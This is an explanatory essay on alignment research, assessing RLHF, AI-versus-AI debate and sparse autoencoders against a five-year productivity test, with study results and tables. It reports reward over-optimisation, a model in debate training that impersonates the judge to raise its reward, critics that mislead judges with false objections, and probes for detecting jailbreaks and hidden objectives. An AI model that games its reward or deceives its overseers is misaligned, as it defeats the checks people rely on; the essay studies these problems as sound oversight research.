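According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last updated in November 2026), Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI have all used RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also has a chapter on RLHF, which covers over-optimisation and disagreement among labellers as standard topics.

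RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in early 2023. Lambert calls it "just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. Three other methods have taken over parts of its job:

- Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, adjusts the language model on the pairs of answers themselves, with no separate reward model. For months it produced no notable models, until people found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller training steps).
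- With AI feedback, a language model makes some or all of the comparisons. Anthropic used this for Claude.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. Lambert places most current innovation here and in training models to reason.

Human preferences remain useful where no program can check the answer, as with tone, clarity or tact.

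The best-known failure is over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it in 2020, when light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training eventually lowered human approval while the reward model's scores kept rising. Reward models can also favour length. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

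Better labelling can reduce these faults, but it can't help much when people are unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. The 2019 labellers had a mild version of this problem when they rewarded copying because it was easy to check. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes Christiano's description of RLHF as a "basic solution", meant to make it easier to work on harder problems such as supervising models through debate.

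### Did commercial value do the work?

A sceptic could argue that the first papers mattered little, because RLHF made language models easier to sell and companies would have adopted it anyway. It also needed little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed. Labellers preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of the much larger GPT-3, which suggests that customers would too.

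Christiano himself accepts part of this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He also thinks that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, because a chat interface that anyone could use mattered more. A critic in the comments replies that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic adds that, among other labs focused on building more capable models, only Anthropic had developed its own version, and it had many of the same people.

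If commercial value were the whole explanation, companies with no connection to the early papers should have built RLHF as soon as they had large language models, but few did. DeepMind used it for a dialogue model, Sparrow, before ChatGPT came out, but three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind. The commercial value wasn't obvious until someone had demonstrated it, and even after ChatGPT, Lambert recalls, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF and thought training on example answers was enough.

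Ouyang and colleagues say that their method follows the 2019 and 2020 papers, and they use the same kind of reward model, drift penalty and reinforcement learning algorithm. However, Böhm and colleagues independently developed part of the 2019 combination, which suggests that the idea would have emerged without OpenAI's paper.

Commercial value probably explains why RLHF spread so quickly after 2022, but not why a working method already existed. The early papers most likely made that method available sooner, though nobody can measure by how many years. One well-funded group also helped by continuing its work after getting poor summaries in 2019, when an outside team might reasonably have moved on.

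### Does it pass the test?

For language models, learning from human preferences became a productive line of work within five years of the 2019 paper. That period ended in September 2024, and RLHF was in real use by the end of 2022 at the latest, which is enough on its own to qualify. The four papers from 2017 to 2022 couldn't have passed the two-group rule by themselves, because Christiano is an author of every one, but Meta's and NVIDIA's models also came out before the deadline. Lambert concludes from the wider literature that training on preferences repeatedly proved hard to replace with examples alone.

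The verdict is less certain for the 2017 setting of games and simulated robots. Other researchers developed the method further there, and *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites several of their systems, including PEBBLE and SURF, as well as a shared benchmark called B-Pref. That shows sustained interest, but the test also requires independent groups to beat strong baselines. The method had large practical success only after researchers moved it to language models, where its first summaries did worse than the opening three sentences of the text.

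## Has debate between AI systems repaid its weak start?

Training on human preferences stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Debate is a proposed workaround in which two AI systems argue over a question and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a single experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. The evidence has improved a lot since then, but that took more than five years, and the results are still mixed.

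### How debate is supposed to work

Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. Each system earns a reward only for winning. They learn through self-play, or playing against copies of themselves, which had already produced superhuman Go programs. Debate applied self-play to a new setting, in which a fallible person decides the winner instead of the rules of a game.

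In an example from the paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about passports, but each system has a reason to mention any fact that undermines the other's case.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". On any kind of question where that is false, training could reward the better liar.

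The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a program, H, that can only do quick calculations ("quick" means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length). Alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If one system proposes an answer and H checks it, they can solve those in NP, such as a large sudoku, which is hard to fill in but easy to check. With two opposing systems and enough rounds, H can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The answer to question q is yes if

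∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on, until H decides in her favour.

Counting prime numbers shows why such a weak judge can be enough. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000, and if she correctly says 41,538, her figure for the upper half must be wrong. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to divide it again, and after about 20 divisions they are arguing over a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and Alice loses. If she had given the true count, Bob could not have pointed to a false half.

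This works only if both sides play perfectly and the judge gets the last step right. The honest side also has to know the correct count for every range, which can take an enormous amount of work. The original scheme assumed that an honest system could carry out an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest system needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that can take exponentially many. Neither result shows how well people judge arguments, and Irving and colleagues called their original complexity argument an analogy that needed experimental support.

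### The digit experiment

The judge in the 2018 experiment was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

Two players who could see the whole picture then took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance, and the judge picked whichever of the two looked likelier. The honest player won on a picture only if it beat all nine possible lies, which it did on 88.9% of pictures when the players revealed six pixels and 85.2% when they revealed four. When the liar didn't have to commit to one lie, the rates fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

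The gain is large, but the baseline is weak. The 59.4% comes from random pixels, whereas the debaters chose theirs by simulating 10,000 continuations per move, with full access to the judge. An honest helper who picked all six pixels alone would probably have beaten 59.4% too. A comparison with a single helper who might be lying would have been more useful, but the experiment didn't include one.

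It was also a toy task that favoured honesty, since a player could reveal a misleading pixel but couldn't fake one. A search algorithm chose the moves and one player was assigned to be honest, so the experiment couldn't show that self-play would teach a system to tell the truth. It also couldn't show that people can follow a debate in words. The researchers built a website where people argued over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they only played informally.

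### Two null results

In 2022 a group based at New York University tested a simplified debate in ordinary language, with people in every role, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues). Fourteen hired writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong answer to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction, and backed each argument with quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations added, but adding the arguments as well didn't improve their accuracy further (71.7%).

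The arguments included no rebuttals, which Parrish and colleagues thought might be the problem. They added counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time they used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first round of arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign of a gain. The paper concludes that debate isn't a helpful format for reading comprehension, but says it might help with highly technical tasks.

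### Hiding the story

Judges in both of these studies could look things up in the story themselves, but those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) never saw it. The study's 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters read the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

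The baseline also changed, from judges working alone to consultancy, in which judges questioned a single expert who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

Michael and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that debate helps judges find the truth on a realistic task. The evidence is only suggestive, because the same few people judged many sessions, six of them were on the research team, and the consultancy sessions began about four months after the debates did.

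AI debaters did better once researchers put more work into them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. In the main test, 21 human judges who had passed a screening phase made 953 judgments.

| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
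| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is probably the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least in arguments about stories. This result depends on the verified quotations because without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

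### When the judge can see everything

A judge who can't read the story will benefit from almost any reliable information about it. Future systems may also reason better than their supervisors, and showing supervisors all the evidence won't fix that.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate with and without a text hidden from the judge. It used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and AI judges of four strengths. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When there was a hidden text, debate also beat a judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, which had no hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and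 strongest judges less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes everything will be right only half the time. When consultants could choose which answer to defend, they chose correctly on 84% of the questions without a hidden text, so the same judge would have been right on 84% of them. With this freedom to choose, judges were still much better at spotting the AI's wrong choices in debate than in consultancy, though they also rejected more right ones.

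*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the freer version of debate. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, and in the debate condition a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, though in one of them the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, both consistent with chance.

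Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. When the critic had no such advantage, judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which would be valuable in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work.

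A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This does not fit well with the 2018 theory, in which a weak judge needs extra rounds to settle harder problems.

### Training by debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge, and the debaters had not been trained to debate, but the original proposal was to train systems by debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model being trained, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

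The baseline soon went wrong. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. Its rewards went up while its accuracy went down. With debate, accuracy rose to a slightly higher peak (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed near it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

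The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on questions with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training by default leads players to fool the judge, unless developers restrict them. They also used a learning rate four times lower for debate, which may by itself have delayed the cheating. The lower rate is a less natural explanation for their finding that an extra round of debate helped further when the judge was weaker.

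Other attempts at training have given mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) used an easier set of mathematics problems and found that solutions became more accurate, but that the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Debate is meant to correct judges who are wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

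In debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while in consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study's 507 human judgments cover five conditions, and the debate percentages fit a group of only 92 people, with 38 right before and 53 after. This group began below 50% on a two-way choice, so some of the rise could come from people dropping an unlucky first guess. With so few people, 57.6% also isn't clearly better than chance. A separate group read debates before discussing them, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is consistent with the first result.

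AI judges gained little in most settings. With no beliefs planted in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve than people did because they already knew most of the answers, but that can't explain why Gemma got worse.

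### Why the results differ

| Study | Judges | Hidden text? | Compared with | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | No, but limited time | Story and quotations | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | No, but limited time | Story and quotations | None |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | Consultancy | Gain with human debaters only |
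| Khan and colleagues | People and AI | Yes | Judge alone, consultancy | Large gain |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI | On three of nine tasks | Judge alone, consultancy | Gain over consultancy; little or none over judge alone without hidden text |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI | No | Consultant defending its own answer | Gain in three of five pairings |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | AI | No | Training without a critic | Small gain in peak accuracy, much more stable |
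| Carro and colleagues | People and AI | No | Same judge beforehand, consultancy | Gain for people, mixed for AI |

Hidden information explains a lot of the pattern, since debate's clearest early gains came when judges couldn't read the text. The choice of baseline explains some of the rest, because debate can more easily beat a consultant who has to lie half the time than a judge working alone with the text.

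Neither factor explains the 2026 gains in settings without hidden text. The successful cases may have two things in common: the debaters had knowledge or abilities that the judge lacked, and the judge could check at least part of what they said. The people in the study by Carro and colleagues had no text hidden from them, but they knew little about mirror life. A strong critic can find a bug in a program that a weaker judge would miss but can confirm once it's pointed out. Code and mathematics are well suited to such checks, so it's unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to questions of taste or ethics, where many of the hardest problems of supervision lie.

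### Did the null results change anything?

Researchers kept pursuing debate after the null results, which led them to change how they tested it. Samuel Bowman of New York University co-wrote both papers that reported null results, as well as the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. His group first added counter-arguments and then, in the 2023 study, added skilled debaters, longer exchanges and a judge who couldn't see the story, all at once. In an undated talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he calls debate between AI systems with a human judge his group's main agenda in this area.

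Hiding the story from judges was a reasonable way to simulate a gap in knowledge, but it also made it easier for debate to succeed. The null results still applied to judges who could see the evidence, and Kenton and colleagues found much the same problem with AI judges in 2024. Elasky and colleagues later discussed the earlier failures and chose a setting with nothing hidden.

Theory and planning depended less on the experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines how a developer might use debate training to argue that a system is safe, though the argument would only hold if debate supplied trustworthy rewards. Government support has also continued. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

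### The verdict

Debate did not become a productive line of work within five years of the 2018 paper. When that period ended in May 2023, the tests on reading comprehension had found no benefit, and the study by Michael and colleagues was still six months away. Debate hasn't qualified through real use either, since none of these studies reports that a developer uses it to train or supervise a released model.

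Debate would probably already pass the test if the window were ten years instead of five. The studies by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues (2026) share no authors, and both found gains over fairly strong baselines with nothing hidden from the judge. A strict reader could object that debate used more compute than the main baseline in both studies. Even so, the results are much better than any available in 2023, when a funder applying the five-year test would have had good reason to give up on debate.

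## Why did sparse autoencoders spread so fast, and what did later tests find?

Sparse autoencoders seemed to produce good results at once, unlike debate, which researchers kept working on through years of poor results. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one into parts that people may be able to interpret. Two papers applied the method to language models in autumn 2023, and it soon became a popular topic in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers did not broadly compare it with strong baselines until 2025, when the simpler baseline methods usually performed better.

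### More concepts than neurons

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and that these directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. Researchers call these stored concepts features.

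A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without any labels. For a list of activations x, it estimates how strongly each feature is present (c₁, c₂ and so on, never below zero) and rebuilds the list from the feature directions f:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, scaled by α, which pushes most of their strengths to zero.

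Suppose a layer has only two neurons but stores three features: French text along (1, 0), legal text along (0, 1) and recipes along (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both French and recipes. If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder could rebuild them as 3 units of French plus 4 of legal text, or as 5 units of recipe. Both are exact, but with α at 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the autoencoder chooses the recipe. (The best strength is actually 4.95, because reducing it slightly from 5 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error.) If the text was a French contract, the autoencoder has identified the wrong feature. The method relies on such coincidences being rare.

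The penalty for using features also causes subtler distortions. A text about pigs is also about mammals, so it should activate both features. But the penalty is smaller if the autoencoder activates only "pig" and keeps a second feature for all other mammals. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) calls this fault absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) showed mathematically that the training objective itself produces such splits. The absence of a general "mammal" feature in an autoencoder is therefore poor evidence that the model has no such concept.

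### From the visual cortex to Claude

Sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, was already well known in neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex represents an image by activating a small number of its many cells. Other researchers later used sparse coding to split the fixed word vectors of early language software into components, so that the vector for "apple" had fruit, dessert and technology components.

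In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to BERT, a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Among the features they found was one for "left" used as a verb. A classifier using only this feature recognised the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for grammatical labelling and 94.1% for an older program.

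The comparison lacked a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. A probe on the same layer would have shown whether sparse coding added anything to what BERT already represented. Yun and colleagues objected that probes can only confirm structure people already expect. Defenders of sparse autoencoders still use this argument.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried a much simpler tool at the AI company Conjecture. In the interim forum report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they made artificial activations from known features and showed that an autoencoder with a single hidden layer could recover those features. According to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the technique struggled on real models. Several people soon repeated the toy experiment, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Outsiders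 check most alignment papers more slowly, but these replications covered only the part that had worked. In *Minor sparse coding update*, slides from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recalled that their report had found substantial differences between toy data and language-model data.

That September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the breakthrough on real models with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They credited both earlier projects and put little emphasis on being first. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict where else it would be active. In the early layers, the features scored far higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical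 decompositions, but in the last they scored hardly any better.

The absolute scores were modest. Of the first five features in one layer, the one for legal terms scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and another scored below zero. The autoencoders also lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the rebuilt version raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, from 25 to 40. None of the interpretability baselines used labelled examples, so the comparison couldn't show whether a feature would detect anything better than an ordinary probe trained on such examples.

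Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published similar findings in October, on a one-layer transformer. Their features included one for DNA sequences. The team also focused mainly on whether people could interpret the features, and left open whether the features beat a probe at any practical task.

Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The team trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, sarcasm and deception. Strengthening a feature changed what Claude wrote in the expected way. In the largest autoencoder, though, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked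 rigorous methods for judging whether the features captured the model's computations. The demonstrations showed that a feature can steer a model, but a direction found from a few labelled examples might have steered it just as well.

### What made the method attractive

Sparse autoencoders were easy to try. Cunningham and colleagues published their code, and one of their training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. A fellowship programme and two charitable funders had supported members of the team, and the topic suited other fellows equally well. Soon people didn't have to train their own, because Google DeepMind released a large collection for its Gemma models. A website called Neuronpedia also let anyone browse features with automatically generated descriptions.

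Researchers could also score each new design by how accurately it rebuilt activations with the same number of active features, and claim an advance if the score improved. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024.

Another reason was the hope of what Cunningham and colleagues call "enumerative safety". If researchers could list every feature in a model and explain the model's computations in terms of those features, they might be able to guarantee that it wouldn't deceive anyone. That made it reasonable to invest in a tool that couldn't yet do much, and large companies did. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying them as its two main goals. The companies' commitment presumably drew in others, which risked the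 crowding that Kitcher's model describes.

Few people checked whether the features were useful. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task, though publication bias may have hidden others. They also found few successes, and most were single examples with baselines of varying quality.

### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing as their test because developers could use it, for example, to detect when a model is about to do something harmful. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For each task, they trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main experiments on a Llama model. Some probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes,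 and these were compared with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods.

They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the available options improved the final result for a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation examples. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This wasn't surprising, because supervised methods do well with enough labels. The autoencoder was supposed to help in harder conditions, where a probe on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn misleading patterns. But it gave no meaningful average improvement when training data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. Logistic regression did better on average when labels were wrong or test examples differed from the training examples.

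For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99, where 0.5 is chance), but its score fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The feature's automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that it was tied to English.

Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage, then removed most of it by improving the baseline. The Anthropic work had combined information from every token, while a standard probe uses only the last one.

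| Autoencoder probe | Baseline | Share of datasets the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Strongest value across all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Either of the above | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

A paper that stopped at the second row could have reported a promising result. The researchers had been more hopeful in an earlier post, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they described their new results as "substantially more negative". They present the study as one carefully tested data point and don't reject the method as a whole. They also concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

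### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test in parallel, which they described in a 2025 forum post. They trained probes to recognise requests with harmful intent, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). They then tested the probes on kinds of prompt and jailbreak that hadn't appeared in training.

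An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, while the best single feature did much worse. Probes on about 20 features could fit the training data, but they lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one on the real activations.

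The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in them. The decision rested on more than one result. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' failures to steer models, remove knowledge from them and detect deception, along with known faults such as absorption. They kept the method as one tool among several and still thought its fundamental faults were worth working on.

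The two studies are less independent than they look, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But these researchers had also helped design several of the autoencoders in use, so they had good reason to hope for better results. That makes their negative findings more believable than a rival's.

### Random features and unreliable scores

The evidence that the features accurately describe what a model represents, whether or not they help in practice, has weakened too. That evidence came mostly from their high interpretability scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders trained on real language models and on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

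In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put the randomness into the autoencoder instead, starting its feature directions at random and letting them move only a little during training. This version nearly matched a normal autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It did just as well at editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak (0.73 against 0.72).

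Letting each direction move "a little" meant letting it turn by up to 37 degrees, which is quite a lot. A direction that started out perpendicular to a feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the researchers didn't let the directions move at all, the share of variation that the autoencoder could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score dropped from above 0.7 to about 0.6, so training the directions does achieve something. Still, even the fully random directions did well enough to worry users of these scores, especially at detecting concepts, where they equalled the trained ones at one setting.

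In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they found were mostly common ones. A safety researcher may care most about the rare ones, since a model might plan a deception only once in a million conversations. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, but don't claim to have refuted the method.

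*SAEBench*, a set of eight tests, was meant to improve evaluation. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on more than 200 autoencoders and found that higher scores on the usual measures didn't reliably bring better practical performance, and that simpler baselines beat the autoencoders on several of the tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) then checked the tests themselves and found that two of them could give worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin also compared four similar designs and could tell them apart with confidence on only seven of 34 scores, four of which simply measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

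Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 probing tasks to argue that sparse autoencoders were no better than logistic regression. *SAEBench* added a version of these tasks after publication. That version was the most reliable test of usefulness, and it is now the best measure of progress for people who build autoencoders.

Researchers are still developing new designs. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) changed how an autoencoder decides which features are active, so that the decision depends less on the overall size of the activations. The accuracy of the best single feature rose from 66.7% to 81.3% on average across eight tasks. This large gain held up over three training runs, but the comparison was with a standard autoencoder, which logistic regression had already beaten.

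### Finding what nobody has labelled

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to Google DeepMind's reading of its results. He argued that probing was the wrong test because even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly might not produce better classifiers. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Unsupervised methods are attractive because they might find something that nobody had thought to label, or for which nobody could collect clean examples.

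A commenter in the same discussion added that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the labellers'. A probe trained on labels would learn the labellers' concept, so it would score better than an autoencoder that had found the model's concept, though the autoencoder might better predict what the model will do.

Nanda replied that developers need to detect harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He also thought that successful uses would be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped. He agreed that most of the impressive uses involved discovery.

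There are several such uses, though simpler methods have caught up with many of them:

- While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed a feature for question marks. It turned out that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking at punctuation. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in one of their datasets with an autoencoder, and then showed that logistic regression could find it too.
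- In a well-known grammar dataset, a single feature helped to reveal that many labels were wrong. Logistic regression also picked out the suspicious sentences, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones. This is one of the few cases where the autoencoder kept a clear lead.
- Marks and colleagues used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too.
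- In an exercise at Anthropic, teams searched for a hidden objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Autoencoders helped, but searching the training data by meaning was also a good method.

Marks accepts that results like the last two weaken the evidence for sparse autoencoders. He still expects some problems to arise for which no suitable data exist, and he thinks almost nothing except autoencoders has a chance of working on those. Another participant doubted that this would happen often, because a developer could put so much effort into creating the data. Neither side has a decisive example. A fair test would have to hide a problem that nobody can describe in advance, then give one group autoencoders and another group the best tools that don't use them.

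Rajamanoharan suggested thinking of sparse autoencoders as something like clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups without labels. Such a tool is useful, but it provides much less than a complete list of a model's thoughts. Researchers continue to find new applications for sparse autoencoders in this more modest role. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites work on document retrieval and on choosing training data.

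### The wait for a strong baseline

The test on 113 datasets came seventeen months after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and almost four years after the one by Yun and colleagues. The missing baseline already existed when both papers came out, since probes of this kind date from 2016 and logistic regression is far older.

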